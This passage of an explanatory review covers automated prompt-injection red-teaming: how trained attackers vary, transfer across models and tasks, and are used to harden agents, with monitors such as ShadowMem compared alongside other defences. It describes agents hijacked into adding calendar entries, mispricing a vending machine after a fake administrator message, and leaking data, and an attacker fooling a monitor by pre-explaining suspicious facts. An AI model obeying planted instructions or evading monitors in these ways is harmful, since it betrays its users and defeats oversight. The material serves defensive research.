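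Tava's other measurements show how much the choice of measure matters. By the end, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen by 37–39%, but only 13–21% passed the usual similarity cutoff for near-duplicates. Part of the fall came from attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the fall to 28–32%. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so the result also depends on when variety is measured.

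Success rates over repeated attempts give a rough check on whether an attacker's attempts are alike, without the need to label them. Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of single attempts and solved 80.4% of tasks within ten. If every task had the same 67% chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts would almost always be enough. Instead, 19.6% of tasks remained unsolved, as one would expect if Slingshot's attempts were much alike. Differences in task difficulty would produce the same pattern, so the result is only a reason to examine the attacks more closely.

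### Rewarding variety

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early remedy from OpenAI. A language model first generates thousands of different goals, each with its own question for checking success. The attacker then writes several attacks on the same goal in sequence, seeing its earlier ones and earning more for a new one that differs from them. To stop it from collecting this reward by changing the subject, the software removes the part of each embedding that represents the goal and compares what is left, $\phi_{\text{style}}$:

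$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \operatorname{sim}\bigl(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\ \phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\bigr)$$

Here $x_T$ is the new attack. The total reward multiplies this term by the success score, so a new style earns little reward unless the attack works. The total reward also includes a length penalty, because attackers had learned to look more diverse by adding arbitrary text. RL-Hammer's attackers later did something similar with irrelevant questions.

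Beutel and colleagues tested jailbreaks on GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied styles.

| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained on success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, multi-step, style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The method greatly increased variety and moderately reduced success. But these success rates were measured with a general filter for unsafe content. The multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time when judged by each goal's own question, because they mostly ignored the assigned goal. On prompt injection, where only the goal's own question counted, style diversity was 0.62 with multi-step training and the style reward and 0.56 without them, a difference within the variation between runs.

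Newer methods reward new strategies more directly. *PIPETTE*'s attacker earns a bonus for a successful attack that its known components explain poorly. *PIPETTE* keeps adding components from new successes, so a new strategy soon stops earning the bonus. On the unseen attacks, its score reached about 0.60 for the Qwen model and 0.77 for the Llama model. *CoFiBreak* reports 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative, but it uses a fixed list of strategies and can't identify any that aren't on it. Rewards for variety can also destabilise training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term helped on unfamiliar tasks with one set of training settings but made training collapse with another.

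### Training against several defenders

In preliminary runs of OpenAI's GPT-Red with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker narrow to one class of attacks. They got more variety by training it against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that no one pattern would work on all of them.

This probably depends on the attacker being able to tell defenders apart, which GPT-Red can do by testing drafts. An attacker that sees only the goal would still do best by always using the pattern with the highest average success. RL-Hammer's joint training encourages a universal pattern because it gives the full reward only to a text that succeeds against both targets.

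In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which they take as evidence that the attacker had learned to inspect each defender and tailor its attack. A single universal attack would have worked on nearly all of them.

Some of the failures may be due to chance, since a target's answers vary. The test also measures variety only between defenders, so an attacker with a different fixed pattern for each of the nine could produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks also vary widely within a single environment, but they base this on reading examples and give no count.

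## Whether learned attacks work on new tasks and other models

An attacker that has settled on one kind of attack can succeed against other agents only if they share the weakness it found. Researchers use "transfer" to mean success on a task or target outside training, but they apply the word to three different tests.

### Replayed, frozen and adapting attacks

Suppose a trained attacker has written a paragraph that makes Mara's agent add "bring biscuits" to her calendar. A chess club uses a different agent, and researchers want to know whether that agent is also at risk.

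They could copy the finished paragraph into the chess club's notes. If this replay works, the same paragraph works against both agents, and anyone who obtains it can use it without a trained model.

They could instead give the attacker the chess club's case and have it write a new paragraph, with no further training and no feedback from the new agent. If the new paragraph works, what the attacker learned applies beyond its training cases.

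Finally, they could let the attacker practise on the chess club's agent before submitting anything, or train it further on that agent. If the attacker succeeds after adapting in this way, it is good at finding weaknesses, but the two agents may not share any.

The first two tests are almost the same when only the model changes. An attacker whose only input is its goal writes the same kind of text for every target, so running it frozen on a new model is much like replaying its earlier attacks. The two tests differ when the task changes, because a frozen attacker can fit its text to the new task.

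In the target curriculum of Yin and colleagues, further training on GPT-5.6-Terra raised the attacker's success rate on that model from 1.9% to 18.3%. If replayed attacks or a frozen attacker fail against a target, that is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

### New tasks for the same target

Yin and colleagues trained PISmith's attacker on 100 question-answering examples from one dataset, Dolly Closed QA. They then froze it and tested it on 13 benchmarks against the same model it had trained against, Meta-SecAlign-8B, where its ASR@1 averaged 0.87. It scored 0.94 on Dolly Closed QA and averaged 0.86 on the other twelve benchmarks, which were new to it. RL-Hammer, trained on the same examples, scored 0.78 on Dolly Closed QA and averaged 0.46 on the other twelve. On a passage-retrieval benchmark, PISmith scored 0.87 and RL-Hammer scored 0.06.

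The attacker's goals, such as planting a phishing link or promoting some content, seem to be of the same few kinds throughout. The results therefore show that PISmith can work on new user requests and documents, but not necessarily on new goals.

A second attacker, trained on 300 examples from three of the benchmarks, raised the average from 0.87 to 0.99. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to the more varied data, but the new training set was also three times as large, and only ten benchmarks remained that the attacker had not trained on.

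Agent tasks were harder. An attacker trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks had an ASR@1 of 0.24 against GPT-5-nano across the whole benchmark. When Yin and colleagues added GitHub tasks from AgentDyn to the training data, ASR@1 rose to 0.52 and ASR@10 rose from 0.38 to 0.75. AgentDojo has no GitHub tasks, so the attacker must have learned something from the added tasks that was useful in other settings. But these averages include workspace tasks like those in training, so the rates on banking, travel and Slack tasks alone could be lower.

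InjecAgent is a weaker test of new tasks than it appears. Wen and colleagues divided 510 cases into 310 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Pairing the benchmark's 17 user requests with its 30 direct-harm instructions also gives 510 cases. If the split was random, almost every instruction in the test set also appeared in training with a different user request. RL-Hammer's attacker seems to receive only the instruction, so many of its test inputs would have been identical to training inputs. PISmith's InjecAgent results use the same split.

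### New goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker against chat models on one set of goals and tested it on another. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples and a scoring rubric, and suggested ways to disguise the request. The rubrics provided the reward during training. Because the larger model needs only a description of the goal, the same procedure works for goals the attacker has never seen.

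| Attacker | Goals used in training | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Best on validation cases | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

Training added 51 points on familiar goals but only 8 to 17 on new ones. Part of this difference arises because a judge model scored attempts at the familiar goals using the rubrics, while mostly rule-based detectors, which can miss an attack that works in an unexpected way, scored attempts at the new ones. On some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer matched it.

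The validation cases used only familiar goals, and the attacker that did best on them was not the best on new goals. Success on some new goals peaked after one pass through the training data, while success on familiar goals kept improving until the third pass. Researchers who want an attacker that works on new goals should therefore set aside some goals for deciding when to stop training and others for the final test.

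### Tasks missing from an attack memory

Evo-Attacker's memory started with examples from only WebShop and HumanEval, but Yan and colleagues also tested the attack on four other benchmarks. On average across three ways of organising the target team, the attack cut the team's score by 42% on both WebShop and HumanEval. It cut the score by 30% and 35% on two research benchmarks, 36% on another coding benchmark, and 54% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

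The memory therefore also helps on tasks that don't closely match its stored examples. The results on research tasks don't show that the whole attacker transfers to new tasks, though, because Yan and colleagues don't say which tasks they used for reinforcement learning. If those included research tasks, training had already adjusted the attacker's weights to them, even though its memory held no examples of them.

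### RL-Hammer across ten models

In October 2025, Wen and colleagues published the broadest test of whether trained prompt injection attackers work on other models. They trained each attacker against a main target and the easy Llama model, then tested it on InjecAgent against ten models without further training. The table leaves out the easy model and GPT-4o-mini. Bold marks the models an attacker trained against.

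| Main training target | SecAlign-8B | SecAlign-70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign-8B | **98%** | 99% | 36% | 11% | 4% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 1% | **83%** | 36% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 45% | 8% | **77%** | 24% | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 17% | 10% | 10% | **92%** | 63% | 5% | 0% |
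| GPT-4o | 14% | 70% | 0% | 38% | 56% | **98%** | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 30% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 5% | **92%** | 0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 40% | 63% | 6% | 17% | 18% | 63% | **29%** | **72%** |

The median success rate is 10% across the table's 48 combinations of an attacker and a model it hadn't trained against. That is far below the rates on the main training targets, but the trained attackers exceeded 5% in 31 of the 48 combinations, while fixed templates never exceeded 5% on any of these eight models.

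Models from the same family often share weaknesses. The attacker trained on SecAlign-8B did just as well on SecAlign-70B, and the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker trained only on the easy-to-attack Llama model reached 43% on SecAlign-8B, which is a fine-tuned version of that model, and no more than 13% on any other model. But the attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5. The attacker trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 36% on Claude 4 Sonnet, while the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet reached only 8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

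Attacks also transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones. The attacker trained against GPT-5 succeeded in 63% of cases on GPT-4o, while the GPT-4o attacker succeeded in 1% on GPT-5. No attacker exceeded 1% on GPT-5 without training against it. But the models don't form a simple scale from easy to hard to attack. The GPT-5 attacker succeeded in only 6% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 36% for the SecAlign-8B attacker. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from different companies, but attackers trained against either one succeeded on the other more than half the time.

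These patterns may depend partly on luck in training, since different RL-Hammer runs settle on different kinds of attack. Each row probably comes from a single trained attacker. If so, the GPT-4o attacker's 70% on SecAlign-70B and 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could result from that one attacker's writing style rather than from anything about GPT-4o. With 100 test cases, the choice of cases alone can shift a result by about 10 points. A second training run could shift a whole row by more than that, and measuring how much would require training several attackers per target.

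### When a plain request also works

Slingshot, the attacker that talks an agent into misusing its tools, succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on its training target, Qwen2.5-32B. Nellessen and Kachman tested a version that sends only one message on eleven other models, without further training. They ran the same 41 difficult tasks with the untrained attacker model under two prompts, one that stated only the goal and one that also asked for adversarial tactics. The middle column shows the result for whichever prompt did better.

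| Target | Untrained | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 45.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 70B | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
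| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The 56.0% on Gemini is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the untrained model had already reached 40.7% there by stating the goal plainly. Training added 15 points on Gemini, compared with 65 on Qwen2.5-32B. The untrained rates are higher on some other models because Nellessen and Kachman chose the tasks for being difficult on Qwen2.5-32B, and other models may not refuse those tasks as often.

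On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker. GPT-5 Nano refused 99.0% of Slingshot's attempts, compared with 61.6% for the untrained model with the adversarial prompt. The commanding style that works on Qwen2.5-32B seems to make these models more likely to refuse. Model family matters less here than in RL-Hammer's results, since Slingshot did better on DeepSeek and Gemini than on any of the three other Qwen models.

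Slingshot's 39.2% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-8B doesn't show that the attack can beat the model's defence when the defence is used as its developers intended. The defence depends on the software marking untrusted content as data, but Slingshot's attacks are sent as user messages, and Nellessen and Kachman ran the model without that separation. Meta-SecAlign-8B was more vulnerable than Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was built from, which Nellessen and Kachman take as a sign that training against one threat can weaken resistance to others. Even the plain request succeeded in 20.0% of attempts on Meta-SecAlign-8B and 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, so much of the difference doesn't come from Slingshot's training.

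### Replaying finished text

Replayed attacks also tend to work on models from the same family. Hofer and colleagues optimised text on Qwen3-4B with GCG, a search method that uses the target model's gradients. They then replayed the text unchanged on larger models, using 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal on which the search had already succeeded at least sometimes.

| Target | Text for one user task | Text for many user tasks |
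|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

Text optimised for many user tasks did worse on the source model than text optimised for a single task, but better on every other model. On Qwen3-32B, the multi-task text kept about three quarters of its original success rate, while the single-task text kept 40%. Text that must work across many requests can't depend as heavily on the details of one request, which may also make it less dependent on the details of one model. GCG doesn't use reinforcement learning, so these results are evidence about replaying attacks, not about what trained attackers learn.

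AutoInject's texts are easy to replay because each one is a short ending for a fixed instruction, so researchers can change the instruction and keep the ending. Chen and colleagues learned endings against GPT-5-nano on five banking tasks, chosen because the attacks worked best there, and replayed them on other models. One test used 16 banking requests with a single attacker goal, and the other used eight pairs of user task and attacker goal from all four AgentDojo environments. For comparison, they trained an RL-Hammer attacker on GPT-5-nano and ran it on the same cases without further training.

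| Target | One goal: AutoInject | One goal: RL-Hammer | Eight pairs: AutoInject | Eight pairs: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | – | – | 10.0% | 25.0% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoInject succeeded in 1.7% of cases in the familiar banking environment and 55.8% across all four environments, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar tasks were harder. The choice of test cases probably matters more than how much they differ from the training tasks. With only eight pairs, each pair accounts for 12.5 percentage points. RL-Hammer's 25.0% success rate on GPT-5-nano comes entirely from the two banking pairs, which resemble its training tasks.

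Chen and colleagues repeated these tests with three random seeds, which was rare among the other experiments. But they gave RL-Hammer only 3,900 training queries, compared with 99,200 in its original InjecAgent training setup, so the table is weak evidence of how well a fully trained RL-Hammer would transfer.

The attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash were also easy to notice, because the agent completed the user's own task in only 6.7% of those runs, compared with 50% without an attack. One recurring ending worked on up to 70 pairs on this model, but Chen and colleagues trace it to examples in the attacker's prompt, so training did not discover it from scratch.

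Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models that were not used in that training. The attacks worked more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This fits the pattern that attacks transfer more easily from strong models to weaker ones. Replays often failed in the test with nine defenders, where an early GPT-Red could tailor its attack to each one.

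### False information travels more easily

In the main experiments, Evo-Attacker attacked teams of agents running on Qwen3-14B. Yan and colleagues also tested it on teams built on four other models, apparently without retraining it. The table shows how far each team's score fell under attack, as a share of its score without an attack. The Qwen row averages three ways of organising the team.

| Model behind the team | Coding | Research | WebShop |
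|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36% | 30% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 37% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49% | 36% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 36% | 56% |

Evo-Attacker did substantial damage to every team, whereas the RL-Hammer and Slingshot tables include some near-zero results. A likely reason is that Evo-Attacker can do harm without planting an instruction, for example by changing a train time. Any model that relies on the timetable will plan around the wrong time, however well its developers have trained it to ignore planted instructions. Prompt injection works only if the model follows an instruction it should ignore, and models differ greatly in how they handle such instructions.

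Evo-Attacker also sees the tool calls that follow each alteration, so it can respond to a new target during the run. This puts it between a frozen attacker and an adapting one. None of the four models was a frontier model in 2026, and a stronger team might detect that a timetable contradicts other information.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025 and earlier. In *Climbing the Hill*, from September 2026, Yin and colleagues tested newer ones. They took the attacker that had trained on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra in turn and ran it, without further training, on six models it had never trained against. It worked on all six, and on each one a single attempt succeeded more often than a fixed attack did. On GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in any of the transfer tests described here, it did well enough that they consider it ready to use as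 is. The attacker also got past SecOPD, a training-based defence built to withstand attacks that adapt to it.

This is a much better result than RL-Hammer's 0–1% on GPT-5, which suggests that a frozen attacker can succeed against a newer model if it has trained against strong enough targets. Training on several models in turn may also have helped by discouraging attacks that depend on one model's quirks. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by training one attacker on a single strong model and another on several weaker ones, with the same number of queries, and testing both on the same new targets.

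Yin and colleagues point out that such an attacker could harm an application whose model it has never been able to query directly. A developer can't rely on limiting access to its model if a similar one is available elsewhere. Defenders also benefit, because a company could run an existing attacker on a new model immediately and train the attacker further only if the attacks fail.

### GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings

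GPT-Red normally tests draft attacks on its target, so its results mostly concern attackers that can adapt to the target. Wallace and colleagues first used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people wrote prompt injections. They removed each human-written attack and had a model write a new one against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and GPT-5.1 apparently wasn't used in that training either.

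GPT-5.5, prompted but not trained to attack, did about as well as the human attackers when it couldn't query the target. It did much better once it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from automated testing, which a model not trained to attack can also use. The rest comes from training, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both made the same number of queries. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so the comparison didn't measure people's ability to think of new ones.

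The office vending machine was a live system. Besides the price cut, GPT-Red had to get the machine's agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack that worked in simulation and then on the real machine posed as a message from a trusted administrator. This is a single demonstration, though, and Wallace and colleagues report no attempts by GPT-5.5 or a person, so GPT-Red's training may not have been necessary for the attack to succeed.

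The ten data-theft scenarios, which targeted OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.4 mini, make a better comparison. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same software, which let them choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks on the harder ones. GPT-Red started training from GPT-5.5's weights, so the two attackers differ only in that training. Its advantage carried over to scenarios it had never seen and to a way of working it hadn't trained with.

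Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times, so a single lucky run is less likely to explain the results, but the ten tasks may still be unusual. The competition and the data-theft scenarios used OpenAI models as targets, and GPT-Red had trained on close relatives of both. GPT-Red's ability to adapt might carry over to another company's agents, but neither test measures that.

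## Training agents to resist learned attacks

A developer with a trained attacker can use its successful attacks to train the target, a method called adversarial training. The developer puts each attack back into the tool return where it worked, lets the agent do the user's task, and rewards it for finishing without obeying the attack. *PIPETTE* uses this reward:

$$r = U(1 - H)$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and $H$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal. Mara's agent would get 1 only if it wrote the summary and left the biscuits out of her calendar. If it avoided the attack by refusing to read the notes, it would get 0.

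An agent that resists the attacks used in training may only have learned to ignore certain phrasings, and real attackers will use others. A useful test therefore uses attacks, tasks and attackers that were not part of training.

### GPT-5.6 against attacks it hadn't seen

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, with reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials against a target, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and left attacks on coding agents out of training entirely.

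GPT-5.6's success rate against these held-out attacks rose above 50% during training and peaked at 89%. Some of the remaining failures come from mislabelled or ambiguous test cases, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes keep any model from a perfect score. They don't say how many such cases there are.

They then had GPT-Red attack each model since GPT-5.3 in scenarios based on the 2025 competition, testing its drafts as usual. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release and was below 4% against GPT-5.6, even without OpenAI's other safeguards.

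But the 4% is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 20 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. The real share of scenarios is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak ones.

GPT-5.6 also had an advantage in this test because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Yin and colleagues trained attackers against the newer models, using a curriculum of targets. These attackers succeeded in 66% of single attempts on GPT-5.6-Luna and 18% on GPT-5.6-Terra, the smaller models in the family.

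Those rates are much higher than the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest. The card gives the share of known attacks that each model resisted. Connectors link a model to services such as email. The last column shows results for stronger attacks.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
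| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Luna resisted about 90% of the stronger attacks, but an attacker trained against it succeeded two times out of three. The tasks differ, so training against Luna may not explain the whole gap, but a high score against known attacks doesn't rule out a successful new one. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the competition's human-written attacks (the one recorded success was a grading error), but people had written those attacks against earlier models, so the same caution applies.

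A model can pass many tests by recognising that a request is dangerous. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) therefore used random, harmless actions as the attacker's goals. The paper's stronger attacker could reliably trick even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

### When more attacks made a weaker defence

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, November 2026), Zorz reported that agents trained on more attacks ended up easier to hijack. The finding comes from *PIPETTE*, which ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small models on 560 cases from AgentDyn and kept every attack that worked at any point in the attackers' training.

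They then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by imitation and by reinforcement learning with the reward above. In imitation, the model learns to repeat, with the attack present, what it had done on the same task without the attack.

The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks that the models hadn't trained on. One was fixed, and in the other two, a language model rewrote the injection up to about 250 times. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best. The table also includes PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns a bonus for new strategies.

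| Model | Source of attacks | Number of attacks | ASR after reinforcement learning | ASR after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

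PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but in three of the four comparisons, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

Only one of the four gaps is large. Qwen3-4B failed in 19 of 40 cases after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 11 after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. Even that difference could be due to chance, and the other three are only one or two cases. The failure rates are also high partly because the researchers chose cases in which, according to Zorz, simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

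The researchers' explanation is that PISmith and RL-Hammer keep finding the same few strategies, so training on thousands of extra attacks may teach the model to resist only those. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise warns that a defender trained against an attacker with a single trick learns to recognise only one pattern.

The results for PIPETTE's attacker support this explanation. Its collection of attacks was the largest and produced the strongest defence in all four settings, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. But the collections also differ in size and in how the attackers sampled their attempts, and the researchers don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

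These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. GPT-Red trained in many environments and against many targets, which should have made its attacks more varied. OpenAI got good results from the weaker half of those attacks, so the most successful ones may not be needed for training. But OpenAI didn't train a second GPT-5.6 on an equally large set of repetitive attacks, so its results can't show how much variety mattered.

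In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers for training a target model: a prompted one, a prompted one that could test drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The target trained by self-play improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. This supports training the attacker, but the experiment covered only direct injections, in which the attacker writes a message directly to the model.

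### Resisting attacks without abandoning the task

A model that is less able to complete tasks is also harder to hijack, so a defense should be judged on ordinary tasks as well as on attacks. In *PIPETTE*'s experiments, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's user tasks before adversarial training, but only about 16% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. The trained model's low attack success rate (ASR) may therefore be partly due to lost ability.

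Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but its reward doesn't show which part of a run went wrong. An agent that ignores the attack but then stops too early gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attack.

PIPETTE's defence training addresses this by scoring each token the agent writes. The developer knows where the attack is during training, and can compute how likely the same token would have been under two different hints:

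$$c_j = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid \text{hint to ignore the attack})}{\pi(y_j \mid \text{hint to obey the attack})}$$

Suppose Mara's agent starts a calendar call with a token that is ten times as likely under the hint to obey. That token's score is then about −2.3, so training makes it less likely. Tokens in the summary should score near zero or above. The software centres and clips the scores before adding them to the advantage for the whole episode. Computing the scores takes two extra passes through the model but no extra tool calls.

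PIPETTE also trains the agent to reason, before it acts, about whether the last tool return contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The researchers added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using the same fixed attack as in the previous test.

| Training | ASR | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Final reward only | 3.6% | 59.8% |
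| With the two checks | 2.4% | 60.8% |
| With the two checks and token scores | 1.4% | 65.0% |

The final reward alone produces most of the added resistance. The token scores mainly help with ordinary tasks, although the gain from 60.8% to 65.0% is only four of 97 tasks.

In its summary of the GPT-Red work, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and attributes the gains to better resistance rather than refusals, but it gives no figures from its checks of either claim. OpenAI ran all of these GPT-5.6 tests on its own models, in most cases with its own attacker, so the results need independent confirmation.

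### A separate model that checks each action

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and train another model to monitor it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShadowMem, which defends against attacks spread over many steps, where each action may look harmless by itself. Before each action, a memory manager updates a short security record with the user's intent and anything suspicious so far. A judge then uses the record to approve or block the proposed action. A single 4-billion-parameter model serves as both memory manager and judge.

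A note in the record may become useful only several turns later, so ShadowMem has a credit assignment problem too. Its training rewards the record $m_t$ written at turn $t$ for every correct decision from then on:

$$R(m_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{decision } k \text{ is correct}]$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, a correct decision two turns later adds one sixteenth as much credit as an immediate one. When a malicious user led the agent through a chain of harmless-looking requests, this setting kept the attack success rate (ASR) to 8.3%. The ASR was 12.5% when later decisions got no credit and 16.7% when they got nearly full credit. All the rates in this test are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that it used about 24 attacks and that the results differ by only one or two cases.

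ShadowMem's other main test used the multi-step injections of Jiang and colleagues.

| Agent's model | ASR without ShadowMem | ASR with ShadowMem | User tasks completed without ShadowMem | User tasks completed with ShadowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.9% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

An untrained version of ShadowMem also blocked every attack, but with GPT-4o-mini it let the agent complete only 5.4% of user tasks. Training therefore mainly taught ShadowMem which actions to allow.

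ShadowMem's training data included the same multi-step attack along with four short ones, so the zeros aren't evidence that a monitor trained only on short attacks can stop long ones. Wang and colleagues also split the cases at random, so many user tasks and attacker goals probably appeared in both halves.

A coding agent running GPT-5.5 also wrote attacks designed to fool ShadowMem. After each failure, it could read the security record and the judge's reasons, then rewrite the attack. Its attacks never succeeded through tool returns, but they succeeded in 25% of cases when it wrote the user's messages instead. In one successful attack, the user gave an innocent explanation in advance for every suspicious fact the record would contain, and nothing available to ShadowMem contradicted it.

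### What training leaves to other safeguards

*AutoPI* describes a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but probably never eliminate it. If so, an agent also needs protection that still works when an attack fools the model.

One defence is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that only has to summarise Mara's notes doesn't need permission to edit her calendar, and without that permission, nothing written in the notes can make it add an entry. CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and others, applies this idea to each task. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before any untrusted data is read. A second model reads the tool returns but can't call tools. Detectors such as PIGuard instead look for attacks in tool returns and discard any they flag.

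*PIPETTE* compares these defences on Qwen3-4B, averaged over five fixed attacks in AgentDojo.

| Defence | ASR | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE's training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

The trained model does best in every column. PIGuard loses useful work because it discards the real notes along with the planted paragraph, and CaMeL struggles when the next step depends on what the agent reads. But these attacks were fixed, which favours a trained model. When two attack methods could rewrite their injections, the better one succeeded against PIPETTE's hardened models in 2.5% to 10% of cases, even with an attacker of only 4 billion parameters. Better wording should help an attacker less against CaMeL, because its main protection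 doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, the researchers didn't test CaMeL against rewritten injections.

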